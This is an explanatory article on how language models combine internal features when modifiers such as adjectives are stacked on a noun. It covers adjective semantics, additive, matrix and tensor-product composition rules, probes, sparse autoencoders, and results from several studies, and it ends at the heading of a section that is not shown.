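# How language models' internal features combine when modifiers are stacked

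## What does it mean for a model's features to compose?

A noun phrase can grow one word at a time, from "shovel" to "yellow shovel" to "old yellow shovel". Each added word is a modifier, a word or phrase that changes the meaning of another expression. Two or more modifiers on the same expression form a stack. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it turns every phrase it processes into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study what those numbers stand for. They want to know how the numbers change when "yellow" is added to "shovel", and again when "old" is added to "yellow shovel".

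Features are properties that a trained model represents internally and uses in its computation. The obvious guess is that they accumulate as modifiers are added. "Shovel" should activate features for tools and digging, "yellow" should add one for the colour, and "old" should add one for age, while all the earlier features stay active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) calls this guess a union of properties and gives the intuition behind it, which is that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The paper uses chains like the one above, with up to five adjectives.

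The guess is reasonable for "yellow", but a model that worked this way would get many other modifiers wrong, so we first need to look at what the words mean.

### What a modifier does to its noun

Linguists sort adjectives by the inferences they allow. The sorting is more or less standard, and Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, gives a formula for each class. "Yellow" is intersective: the yellow shovels are exactly the things that are both yellow and shovels. If the bars stand for the set of things an expression is true of, then

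$$\|\text{yellow shovel}\| = \|\text{yellow}\| \cap \|\text{shovel}\|$$

Being yellow and being a shovel are independent properties, so "yellow" still applies when a different noun describes the same object. If the yellow shovel is also a birthday present, it is a yellow birthday present.

"Skillful" fails that swap. Morzycki (2013), in *The Lexical Semantics of Adjectives*, takes a skillful surgeon who is also an arsonist, and who may be quite bad at arson. All that survives is the guarantee that a skillful surgeon is a surgeon:

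$$\|\text{skillful surgeon}\| \subseteq \|\text{surgeon}\|$$

Adjectives that offer this guarantee and no more are subsective.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) contrasts "small elephant" with "red car". A red car is a vehicle and also a red vehicle, while a small elephant is an animal but hardly a small animal, so "small" looks non-intersective. Morzycki reports that most semanticists now think "small" is intersective but has a varying standard of comparison, so that "small elephant" means "an elephant, and small for an elephant". The noun usually supplies the standard, but context can too, as when "a big snowman" means one thing if a toddler built it and another if a fraternity did. Whether or not "small" is intersective, a model can't just add a fixed quantity of smallness, because the amount depends on something else in the phrase or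 sentence.

Then there are adjectives that take the noun away. On the traditional account "fake" is privative, which means that no fake gun is a gun and the two sets have nothing in common:

$$\|\text{fake gun}\| \cap \|\text{gun}\| = \varnothing$$

Partee lists the prefixes "ex-", "pseudo-" and "non-" as having the same property. "Alleged" is weaker than these, since an alleged thief may or may not be a thief.

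Partee doesn't believe in the privative class. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", and the question would make no sense if "gun" already excluded the fakes. She proposes that "fake" widens the noun's meaning, so that "gun" temporarily covers imitation guns and "fake" then picks those out. The two accounts suggest different things to look for in a language model. If "fake gun" means something outside the set of guns, the features that mark real guns might well switch off. If "fake" widens the meaning of "gun", many of those features could stay on while others indicate that the object doesn't shoot. I wouldn't rely heavily on either prediction, since a theory of truth conditions isn't directly about activations, but Partee's account does mean that gun features staying on would not by themselves be a mistake.

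The deeper split is between adjectives that name a property and adjectives that operate on the noun's meaning. Morzycki points out that a set of yellow things makes sense, but a set of "alleged individuals" does not. "Alleged" has to take the meaning of its noun as an input and return a new meaning. A feature that activates alongside others is a natural way to represent a property, but it is much less clear what would represent an operation.

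Degree words such as "very" modify the adjective rather than the noun. "Very" raises the threshold the adjective sets, so a very old shovel is an old shovel, but an old shovel needn't be very old. The adjective must have a scale, which is why "very wooden" sounds odd. Negation reverses what it applies to, so the meaning depends on how much of the phrase is negated. "Not very good" denies "very good", which strictly leaves room for "good", although most speakers use the phrase to mean something close to "bad". A second "not" also undoes the first, unlike a second "yellow", which adds nothing to the description of a shovel.

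### When the order of a stack matters

The order of purely intersective adjectives should not affect truth. "A famous Canadian surgeon" and "a Canadian famous surgeon" both describe someone who is famous, Canadian and a surgeon. Morzycki adds that most people still feel some difference between the two phrases but find it hard to say what it is.

With operations in the stack the difference is plain. Partee defines "former" roughly as follows: a former *N* was an *N* at some past time and is not one now. Morzycki's definition of "alleged" says that someone is an alleged *N* if they are an *N* in every possible world compatible with the allegations. Nesting the two definitions gives two different results:

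- "alleged former thief" = alleged(former(thief)): according to the allegations, this person used to steal and has stopped.
- "former alleged thief" = former(alleged(thief)): people used to allege that this person was a thief, and they no longer do.

Suppose the police accuse Ana of theft in March and withdraw the accusation in June. In July she is a former alleged thief but not an alleged former thief, because nobody is now alleging anything. A model that stored the phrase as an unordered collection of "alleged", "former" and "thief" could not distinguish her from a man whose neighbours say he used to be a thief.

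More ordinary phrases nest too. Slate (2014) contrasts "fake Malaysian ivory", which passes for ivory from Malaysia, with "Malaysian fake ivory", which is imitation ivory that comes from Malaysia. *An Empirically Motivated Reinterpretation of Dependency Grammar* gives the example "typical French house", which means a house typical of French houses and so has the structure [typical [French house]].

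English speakers also prefer some adjective orders for reasons that have little to do with truth. The title of *Black Big Boxes* (2024), a study of adjective order in language models, breaks one of these preferences. In *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences*, Scontras, Degen and Goodman (2019) identify subjectivity as the best predictor of order, with the less subjective adjective tending to be nearer the noun. These preferences complicate any comparison of "old yellow shovel" with "yellow old shovel" inside a model. A model is trained to predict text, so its activations may differ between the two phrases because one order is unusual, even if it assigns them the same meaning.

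### Compositionality, systematicity and new combinations

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way the syntax puts them together. Partee compresses it to "syntax is an algebra, semantics is an algebra, compositionality is homomorphism". A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure. Here it means that combining two words and then interpreting the result gives the same answer as interpreting each word and then combining the interpretations. Applied to a model, with *r* for the internal representation of an expression, the condition reads

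$$r(\text{yellow shovel}) = G\big(r(\text{yellow}),\, r(\text{shovel})\big)$$

where the same *G* has to serve for "yellow bucket" and "old shovel" as well.

Without limits on *G*, this rules out almost nothing, since a table with one entry for every pair of words would qualify. Partee similarly doubts that compositionality in language is a straightforward empirical claim, but defends it as a good working principle. To make a testable claim about a model, researchers have to either commit to a simple *G* or fit *G* on some phrases and check it on others.

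Systematicity concerns which abilities occur together. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, observed that anyone who can think a given thought can also think others with related content. For example, a system that can represent "yellow shovel" and "old bucket" should also be able to represent "old shovel" and "yellow bucket". They took this as a powerful argument that the mind is not, at the level of cognition, a connectionist network (a network of simple interconnected units). They did consider that such a network might implement a mind that combines symbols. That possibility is the interesting one for language models, because they are networks of this general kind and training may or may not have led them to combine parts in a structured way.

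Dhar and colleagues test systematicity through inference. Given that a red car is a car and that a red car is a vehicle, a model should infer that a red car is a red vehicle. It should not infer in the same way that a small elephant is a small animal. Their tests use one adjective at a time.

Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers used to measure it by training a network from scratch on an artificial set of phrases and withholding certain combinations until the test. Dhar and colleagues argue that this design works poorly for today's pretrained models, because so much of the test material has probably appeared in their training data. Likewise, a model could respond correctly to "old yellow shovel" by applying a general rule or because the phrase was in its training data, and the response alone doesn't show which.

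### Where the words meet inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each token position. Each layer adds an update to each vector. The running total, which is the starting vector plus all the updates so far, is called the residual stream. The updates come from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and from feed-forward blocks, which process the information already at each position.

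In models that generate text from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, because a model learning to predict the next token mustn't have access to that token. In "old yellow shovel", the position of "old" gets no information from the other two words, "yellow" can use information from "old", and "shovel" can use information from both. The vector at "yellow" is therefore the same whether the next word is "shovel" or "submarine".

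This is why studies of English adjectives so often measure at the noun, the first position where the whole phrase is available. Later positions, such as a full stop after the phrase, can also draw on all of it. In "small elephant", the vector for "small" can't adjust to a noun that comes after it, so any adjustment happens at the noun or later. In French, "jaune" follows "pelle", so the noun's own vector can't reflect the colour. Models such as BERT, which process text in both directions, don't have these limits.

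This order of arrival doesn't always match how the meanings nest. In "alleged former thief", "alleged" comes first but applies last, and "former" can't apply until "thief" appears. The model could still reach the right interpretation, because the noun's position passes through many layers, and earlier layers could apply "former" before later ones apply "alleged". In "very old shovel" the order helps, because "very" modifies "old" and the two can combine before the noun appears.

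### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

So far "feature" has meant a property that the model represents and uses, with nothing said about what form it takes. The linear representation hypothesis supplies the form: features are directions in the space of activation vectors. Bolik and colleagues write it as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here *x* is the vector at some position and layer, *b* is a constant offset, each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and the non-negative number *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Models presumably represent far more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and each feature slightly changes the measured strength of others. The hypothesis requires that the model work despite this interference.

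In this picture, the obvious guess about shovels is that if the vector for "shovel" is *b* plus some amount of a tool direction and a digging direction, the vector for "yellow shovel" is the same sum plus some amount of a yellow direction. The equation doesn't imply this, because it requires only that every activation be a weighted sum of features, and doesn't specify how the features of a phrase relate to those of its words. A model could have a separate direction for yellow shovels and drop the general shovel direction whenever that one was present, and the equation would still hold. The hypothesis itself is also disputed. Bolik and colleagues cite work that found features arranged in circles and helices, which single directions describe poorly.

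Researchers have two main tools for studying features. One is the probe, a simple model trained to read information from the activations. In the most common version, researchers pick a property, collect activations from texts with and without it, and fit a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. If the classifier does well on texts it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. Another version predicts the whole vector of a phrase from the vectors of its parts. The web notes *Compositionality & Semantic Probes* point out that the form of such a probe is a hypothesis about how the parts combine. If a probe that can only add succeeds, composition in the model is probably close to addition, but if only a very flexible probe succeeds, the probe itself may be doing the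 composing.

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of properties. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large number. Its encoder computes

$$F(x) = \tau\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

and its decoder then rebuilds the activation as $W_d F(x) + b_d$. Each row of the matrix $W_e$ acts as a detector for one unit, the biases $b_d$ and $b_e$ shift the values, and the function τ sets low values to zero. With the simplest choice of τ, a unit whose detector gives 0.8 stays at 0.8, and one whose detector gives −0.3 goes to zero. Training pushes the SAE both to rebuild *x* accurately and to keep most units at zero.

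Bolik and colleagues strictly distinguish the units of an SAE, called latents, from features. A feature belongs to the model, while a latent is learned by the SAE and may or may not match a feature. The set of latents active on a word or phrase is its signature. Under the union of properties, the signature of "yellow shovel" should contain everything in the signature of "shovel", but in practice it does not. A signature shows only whether each latent is on or off, so a latent whose activation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 stays in it, while one that falls from 0.02 to zero drops out.

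### Present, combined, used

People who say that a model "composes" the features of a phrase may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

In the weakest sense, features compose if information about the parts is present. For example, a probe can recover from the vector at "shovel" that the shovel is yellow and old. Attention could put this information there just by copying the adjectives forward, without combining them with anything. Dhar and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from every fifth layer to predict whether an inference holds, and the classifiers beat a random baseline. This goes somewhat further than recovering the words, since the right answer depends on how the adjective and noun relate. The researchers caution that a probe shows that information is present but can't determine whether the model uses it.

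A stronger claim is that the model combines the parts by a regular rule, as in the equation with *G*. To support this claim, researchers have to fit the rule on "yellow bucket", "old shovel" and many similar phrases, then measure how closely it predicts the actual vector for "yellow shovel". The candidate rules range from plain addition to operations in which the modifier transforms the noun.

To test the remaining claim, that the model uses the result, researchers have to change activations, not just read them. They might remove the yellow direction at the noun and check whether the model still gives the right colour when asked. Or they might copy an activation from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

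None of these results guarantees the next. The residual stream could contain a regular sum that no later layer uses. A model could also make good use of a representation of "yellow shovel" that it had memorised whole rather than built by a rule. Stacking modifiers widens the gap between representing the words and combining them. Knowing which two words occurred is nearly enough to work out the meaning of "fake gun", but a probe could recover all three words of "alleged former thief" perfectly without determining which of two quite different people the phrase describes.

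## How could one vector hold several modifiers at once?

A transformer has one vector at the position of "shovel" in "old yellow shovel", with as many entries as the vector for "shovel" alone. The same entries have to hold whatever the model represents there about age and colour, along with what it represents about shovels. So the combining rule *G* has to fit information from several words into a vector of fixed size and keep it usable by later layers.

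Researchers worked out the main candidates for *G* years before transformers existed, using a simpler kind of vector. In distributional semantics, a word's vector records which other words tend to occur near it in a large collection of text (a corpus). For example, "shine" might have a high value in the vector for "moon" and a value of zero in the vector for "dog". Researchers can count the neighbours of the phrase "red moon" the same way if the phrase is common enough. They then compare this observed vector with the one predicted by applying a rule to the vectors for "red" and "moon". Homomorphism error similarly compares actual and predicted vectors inside a trained model.

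### Adding the vectors

The simplest rule adds the adjective's vector *a* to the noun's vector *n*, with two fixed weights that are often both 1:

$$p = \alpha a + \beta n$$

Mitchell and Lapata compared this rule with one that multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so that $p_i = a_i n_i$. *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices* (Baroni and Zamparelli, 2010) describes the sum as roughly a union of features and the product as closer to an intersection. Slides by Vecchi, Zamparelli and Baroni (2013), *Determining order restrictions in recursive modification using compositionality in distributional semantics*, give a small example. "Red" often occurs near "blood", so its entry for "blood" is 19.1, while "moon" has 1.2 and the phrase "red moon" has only 0.2. Adding the vectors for "red" and "moon" gives 20.3 for "blood", about half of the sum's entry for "planet", because addition carries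 over all the associations of "red", including those that don't fit the moon. Multiplying them gives 22.9 for "blood", far below the product's 371.8 for "planet".

With both weights at 1, each stacked modifier adds another vector to the sum. "Old yellow shovel" becomes old + yellow + shovel, and "yellow old shovel" becomes the same vector. Each modifier also contributes the same vector in every phrase, so the step from "yellow shovel" to "old yellow shovel" should equal the step from "red bucket" to "old red bucket". This is a strong prediction that is easy to check. It can't hold for every modifier, because a second "not" should undo the first, but the sum would add the "not" vector again.

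Other weights leave a trace of the order. Suppose the rule combines "yellow" with "shovel" and then combines "old" with the result:

$$p = \alpha\,\text{old} + \beta(\alpha\,\text{yellow} + \beta\,\text{shovel}) = \alpha\,\text{old} + \alpha\beta\,\text{yellow} + \beta^2\,\text{shovel}$$

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the outer adjective gets a weight of 0.5, the inner one 0.4 and the noun 0.64. Swapping the adjectives swaps their weights, so the vector reflects their order. But it does so ambiguously, because a low weight on "yellow" could equally well mean that the shovel is only yellowish. The noun's weight also shrinks with each added adjective, and after five it would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

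### Letting the adjective transform the noun

Even "red" does different things to different nouns. Baroni and Zamparelli point out that a red Ferrari is red on the outside, a red watermelon is red on the inside, and with a red traffic light it's the signal that is red. Semanticists had long treated adjectives as functions from noun meanings to noun meanings, so the two researchers gave each adjective a matrix that acts on the noun's vector:

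$$p = A n$$

When an adjective's matrix multiplies a noun's vector, each entry of the result is a weighted sum of all the noun's entries, so the adjective's effect can depend on the noun. The researchers hoped that a matrix for "green" would produce colour from the features of a chair and politics from the features of an initiative. They didn't test that case directly, but their method worked best for frequent adjectives with many meanings.

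Baroni and Zamparelli learned the matrices from 26,440 adjective-noun phrases, which they collected from a corpus of 2.8 billion words. The phrases used 36 adjectives, including "big", "red", "possible" and "different". For each adjective, they fitted a matrix that turned the noun vectors into the phrase vectors, each time leaving out the phrase they were about to predict. The matrices predicted the left-out phrases significantly better than addition and multiplication did.

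A stack applies one matrix after another, and the order can matter. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad n=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

*B* doubles the first entry of a vector, and *A* adds the first entry to the second. If *n* = (1, 0), applying *B* first gives *Bn* = (2, 0), and then *ABn* = (2, 2). Applying *A* first gives *An* = (1, 1), and then *BAn* = (2, 1), because *A* added the first entry to the second before *B* doubled it.

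Two matrices can also give the same result in either order. If the matrices for "old" and "yellow" changed different entries of a vector, and neither depended on the entries that the other changed, both orders would give the same vector. A model that worked this way could represent "old yellow shovel" and "yellow old shovel" identically while still giving "alleged former thief" and "former alleged thief" different vectors.

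Matrices need many more numbers than addition does. Baroni and Zamparelli's vectors had 300 entries, so each adjective needed 90,000 numbers instead of 300, and they had at least 200 or so nouns to fit each adjective. If adjectives are matrices, a linear map for "very", which modifies adjectives, has to turn 90,000 numbers into another 90,000, which takes 8.1 billion weights. The modifiers are also hard to recover from the result, since many different pairs of matrices would turn *n* into (2, 2).

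### Two adjectives on one noun

Vecchi, Zamparelli and Baroni (2013), in *Studying the recursive behaviour of adjectival modification with compositional distributional semantics*, tested these rules on phrases with two adjectives, such as "rapid social change". As far as they knew, nobody had studied distributional vectors for stacks before. Besides weighted addition, the product and one matrix per adjective, they tested a rule from Guevara that has one matrix for the adjective slot and one for the noun slot, whichever words fill them:

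$$p = W_1 a + W_2 n$$

To collect only real stacks, they discarded any phrase that also occurred with a comma, "and" or "or" between its adjectives, because such a phrase may only be listing two properties. They also dropped phrases built on very common adjective-noun pairs, which may be fixed expressions. Of the 1,438 phrases that remained, 621 had a flexible order, meaning that each order occurred more than ten times in the corpus. The other 817 were rigid, meaning that one order occurred more than 20 times and the other, such as "social rapid change", never did.

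Vectors for rare phrases can be unreliable, so the researchers had crowd workers check 600 of them. The workers rated how closely each phrase was related to its three nearest neighbors in the vector space, and the researchers used the 320 phrases with the better ratings as targets. They fitted the rules that have parameters to 74,767 pairs, each containing a noun and a phrase with one adjective. These pairs included no stacked adjectives, so a good prediction for a stack had to come from applying a one-adjective rule twice.

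The scores below are average cosines between predicted and observed vectors. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Rule | All 320 stacks | Flexible order | Rigid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-by-entry product | 0.424 | 0.468 | 0.384 |
| Weighted addition | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.558 |
| One matrix per slot | 0.618 | 0.622 | 0.614 |
| One matrix per adjective | 0.655 | 0.675 | 0.637 |

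Even the product's cosine of 0.424 is higher than 99% of the cosines between pairs of observed stacks, so every rule captures something real. But the direction predicted by the best rule, with a cosine of 0.655, accounts for only about 43% of the observed vector's squared length.

The product and the adjective matrices did significantly better on flexible stacks than on rigid ones. Vecchi and colleagues suggest that flexible stacks are closer to intersective, meaning that friendly helpful staff are both friendly and helpful. In the rigid stack "rapid social change", "rapid" modifies "social change" as a single concept. The observed vectors fit this reading. In their slides, flexible stacks have an average cosine of 0.555 with their bare noun, against 0.457 for rigid ones. But the two orders of a flexible stack aren't necessarily synonyms. The nearest neighbours of "national daily newspaper"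 include "major newspaper", while those of "daily national newspaper" include "well-known journalist". Plain addition and the product can't produce this difference.

The researchers also built vectors for the orders that never occur, to test whether the rules could distinguish "rapid social change" from "social rapid change". In general they could. A rigid phrase was closer to the same adjective in both orders ("social" in the example), which comes second in the normal order and first in the reversed one. Even the product passed the test, although it gives identical vectors for the two orders. So the test mostly detects which adjective dominates the phrase, and a rule can pass it without representing any nesting. The best predictor of order compared how strongly each adjective is associated with the noun in the corpus, without using phrase vectors.

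This evidence is useful because it concerns stacked modifiers directly, but it is about word statistics. A corpus vector averages over every use of a phrase, whereas a transformer computes a new vector each time the phrase appears.

### How much of a newer embedding is a sum?

Sentence embeddings are closer to the activations inside a language model. An embedding model, usually a transformer, turns a whole sentence into one vector. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such vectors are sums. It used 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants, such as a request for an adventure movie at a particular cinema in Newark. Labels mark the kinds of information in each sentence, which in that request are genre, theatre name and location. The 47 labels occur in 90 different combinations.

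The researchers averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of labels. They fitted one vector per label to 89 of these averages and predicted the remaining average by adding the vectors for its labels. They repeated this for every combination and, as a baseline, did the same with shuffled labels.

| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | True combination among the five nearest | Same, shuffled |
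|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 4.7% |

Most of Llama's cosine comes from the vectors all pointing in similar directions, since shuffled labels still give 0.815, so its high value doesn't show that Llama fits best. The effect is even clearer in the same team's results for an untrained version of BERT, where the cosine is 0.988 for both real and shuffled labels. That network placed the true combination among the five nearest 44% of the time, both before training and after a million training steps. Presumably sentences with the same labels share many words, and even random processing preserves some of that overlap. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate how much these models have learned about combining meanings.

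Baselines also matter when comparing layers. Guo and colleagues report that additive structure grows through the layers of SBERT and then drops at the last one, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. The shuffled baseline falls further there, from 0.83 to 0.49. Relative to its baseline, the sum fits best at the last layer, although the share of correct retrievals falls slightly.

The labels in this test are kinds of information, so a sentence gets "location" whether the place is Newark or Paris. The averaging also removes much of the detail specific to each sentence. The study's closest test to stacked modifiers uses suffixes. Guo and colleagues took 278 words such as "weightily", which is "weight" plus "-y" plus "-ly", and predicted their vectors in an older model called word2vec by adding a vector for the root and one for each suffix. The average cosine similarity between the predicted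 and actual vectors was 0.44, which is higher than any random baseline but which they acknowledge is low.

Adjectives come back in work on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space so that matching pairs are close together. Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, approximate the vector for an adjective-noun caption as

$$u_{\text{green house}} \approx u_0 + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{house}}$$

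Here $u_0$ is the average vector of all the captions in a set, and $u_{\text{green}}$ is the average vector of the captions that contain "green", minus $u_0$. The researchers call vectors like $u_{\text{green}}$ ideal words. These vectors differ from the ones CLIP gives to the actual words. If the approximation were exact, the captions for all 1,000 possible stacks of 5 ages, 10 colours and 20 nouns would span at most 1 + 4 + 9 + 19 = 33 dimensions.

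Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on two image collections in which each label is an attribute and an object. On MIT-States, comparing each image with 28,175 full caption vectors found the right pair 7.7% of the time. Building the vectors from 360 ideal words instead raised this to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, the full captions did slightly better, 12.4% against 10.8%. All four accuracies are low, but replacing the full caption vectors with sums of ideal words did little harm.

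The phrase vectors contain more than the sums of their ideal words. When the researchers gave an image generator the ordinary encoding of "a photo of a green house", the noun affected the meaning of "green", but when they used a sum of ideal words, "green" meant only the colour. Their closest example to stacked modifiers is a plot of eight captions that vary "big" or "small", "cat" or "dog", and "eating" or "drinking". The eight points form a rough box with nearly parallel edges, as expected if the vectors add, but the plot illustrates this pattern without measuring it.

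### Which colour goes with which object?

CLIP's scoring method helps explain when sums are enough. CLIP scores a caption against an image by taking the inner product of their vectors, and it treats probability as proportional to *e* raised to that score, so a sum in the exponent becomes a product of probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the image vectors, that caption vectors are exact sums if and only if the captions' factors, such as colour and shape, are independent given the image. This is plausible for a picture of one red cube, since the colour can be judged without knowing the shape.

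Now take a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere. If caption vectors are sums, then

$$u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}} = u_{\text{blue cube}} + u_{\text{red sphere}}$$

because each side contains the same four ideal words and $u_0$ twice. So for any image at all, the two right captions have the same total score as the two wrong ones, and the model can't rank both right captions above both wrong ones. A single vector for the phrase "red cube, blue sphere" has the same trouble, since as a sum it is identical to the vector for "blue cube, red sphere". Keeping track of which property belongs to which thing is called the binding problem. Trager and colleagues' captions describe one object each, so their results don't bear on it.

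A transformer can avoid some of this because it has a vector at every position. In "red cube, blue sphere", the vector at "cube" can't include "blue" because that word hasn't appeared yet. The difficulty starts when one vector has to hold the whole sentence, for example at a full stop or in a sentence embedding. It can also arise when modifiers are stacked on a single noun. "Very old yellow shovel" and "old very yellow shovel" contain the same four words, and plain addition can't represent which adjective "very" applies to.

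Smolensky's tensor product representations solve the problem by attaching each word to a role before adding. Each word, or filler, has a vector *f*, each role has a vector *r*, and the whole structure is

$$E = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The product *f* ⊗ *r* is a grid that holds every entry of *f* multiplied by every entry of *r*. For the coloured objects, let the colours be fillers and the shapes be the roles they fill. Say that red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), cube is (1, 0) and sphere is (0, 1). Then

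$$\text{red}\otimes\text{cube} + \text{blue}\otimes\text{sphere} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{blue}\otimes\text{cube} + \text{red}\otimes\text{sphere} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two scenes now have different representations, and a simple operation called unbinding reads out the colour of either object. Multiplying the first grid by the cube vector gives (1, 0), which is red, and multiplying the second by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is blue. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so the role vectors need at least as many entries as there are roles.

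### A sparse autoencoder built from fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that language models organise their activations in this way. Their formula for an activation *h* is

$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where vec lays the grid out as a list, and the matrix *W* and offset *b* fit it into the model's own vector. The researchers choose the fillers and roles, then learn their vectors, *W* and *b* from the model's activations.

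Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on sentences all of the form "the linguist will see the student." Using 77 occupations for the subject and object and five verbs gave them 29,645 sentences, each with exactly three filler-role pairs. They chose this rigid pattern so that they would know which concepts to expect. They tested three embedding models and three language models, and for the language models they used the last layer's vector at the full stop. On sentences not used for fitting, the formula accounted for 90% to 94% of the variance in the embedding models and 64% to 74% in the language models.

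The link to sparse autoencoders comes from running the formula backwards. To check whether "linguist" is the subject, subtract *b* from the activation and apply an approximate inverse of *W* to recover the grid. Then unbind the subject role, and take the inner product of the result with the vector for "linguist". All these steps are linear, so they collapse into a single row of weights:

$$d = (W^{+})^{\top}(u_{\text{subject}} \otimes f_{\text{linguist}})$$

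Here $W^+$ is the approximate inverse and $u_{\text{subject}}$ is the vector that unbinds the subject role. This row works as the encoder of one SAE latent once a bias is added and negative values are set to zero. Zhang and McCoy built 159 such latents, for 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, without training an SAE. They compared this constructed SAE with two trained ones. The top-k SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents and is trained without labels, while the supervised SAE learns one latent for each known pair.

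The table gives two scores for each SAE. *R*² is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Quality is the chance that a latent is more active on a random sentence that contains its concept than on one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Top-k: *R*², quality | Supervised: *R*², quality | Constructed: *R*², quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980, 72.52% | 0.968, 99.99% | 0.929, 99.77% |
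| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989, 92.63% | 0.987, 97.26% | 0.968, 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979, 80.84% | 0.965, 99.40% | 0.916, 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971, 94.11% | 0.998, 99.78% | 0.993, 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984, 93.97% | 0.989, 99.85% | 0.982, 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990, 97.94% | 0.991, 99.45% | 0.985, 99.92% |

The constructed SAEs do nearly as well as the trained ones, which is impressive for latents derived from a formula, but their reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for the formula than they look. On Qwen3-8B the constructed SAE scores 0.993, while the formula itself accounts for only 0.71 of the variance. The SAE probably scores higher because it takes graded strengths from the actual activation, whereas in the formula each pair is either present or absent. If so, the 0.993 mainly shows that activations on these sentences vary along the 159 chosen directions. Neither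 score measures whether only a few latents are active at a time, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

With one filler per role, the tensor product formula is a sum of three vectors, but it derives the directions for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" from one shared vector for "linguist". Ordinary addition could use two unrelated directions instead. Zhang and McCoy tested whether the shared vector matters by withholding seven nouns from subject position and seven others, including "linguist", from object position, and predicting the sentences with the missing pairings. In the three embedding models, the average *R*² fell only from 0.973 to 0.951, which would be hard to explain if the directions were unrelated. The test was a little easy because the other two pairings were familiar in nearly all these sentences. They didn't repeat it with sentences in the language models.

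Zhang and McCoy used activation patching to test whether the models use this structure. A typical prompt says that the actor will see the student, and then that the student will be seen by the..., so a model should continue with "actor". They either copied in an activation from a run about a linguist or used their formula to calculate the change from replacing "actor" with "linguist" in the subject role. In all three language models, the effects of the copied and calculated patches had a correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions. So replacing the subject works like adding a fixed vector, and the model's output depends on that vector. Simple addition with separate subject and object directions also predicts this.

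### Roles for a stack of modifiers

Zhang and McCoy's sentences contain no adjectives, and every role has one filler, so applying their account to stacked adjectives requires choosing the roles. One option is to define roles by kind of property, so that "old" fills an age role, "yellow" a colour role, and "shovel" a noun role. The order of the adjectives then makes no difference, and each compatible adjective adds a role-filler pair without changing the others, which agrees with the union of properties.

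Another choice of role is a modifier's distance from the noun. In "alleged former thief", "former" would take the inner role and "alleged" the outer one, and in "former alleged thief" they would swap. Unbinding could then distinguish someone who allegedly used to steal from someone who used to be accused of stealing. But adding "yellow" to "old shovel" to make "old yellow shovel" would move "old" from the inner role to the outer one. An SAE latent for "old, inner" would switch off and one for "old, outer" would switch on, so the signature would lose a latent even though the shovel is as old as before.

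Both choices have problems with more complex phrases. If two adjectives share a role, as "clever" and "kind" might in "clever kind doctor", unbinding returns the sum of their vectors. That may be good enough for two virtues, but within the role it has the same limits as addition. "Very old yellow shovel" needs a role within a role, because "very" has to attach to "old", and each extra level multiplies the size of the grid. Zhang and McCoy's grids for Qwen3-8B have 256 × 4 = 1,024 entries, and one more level with the same roles would make 4,096. *W* can compress a large grid, as it did in their experiments with small networks that copied or reversed sequences of numbers. But none of their experiments included nested bindings, so they don't show how well compression would preserve a nested stack.

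The 2013 results offer an indirect test. In Zhang and McCoy's formula, binding a filler to a role and then applying *W* has the same effect as multiplying the filler by a matrix that belongs to the role. If the rule with one matrix per slot combines an outer adjective *x*, an inner adjective *y* and a noun *n*, it gives

$$p = W_1 x + W_2 W_1 y + W_2^2 n$$

This is a filler-role representation with three roles, each with its own matrix. It predicted observed stacks better than weighted addition but worse than one matrix per adjective. This may be because the roles determine where an adjective belongs but don't adjust its contribution to the noun, so "small" adds the same vector to "elephant" as to "mouse".

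## How do researchers test composition inside a model?

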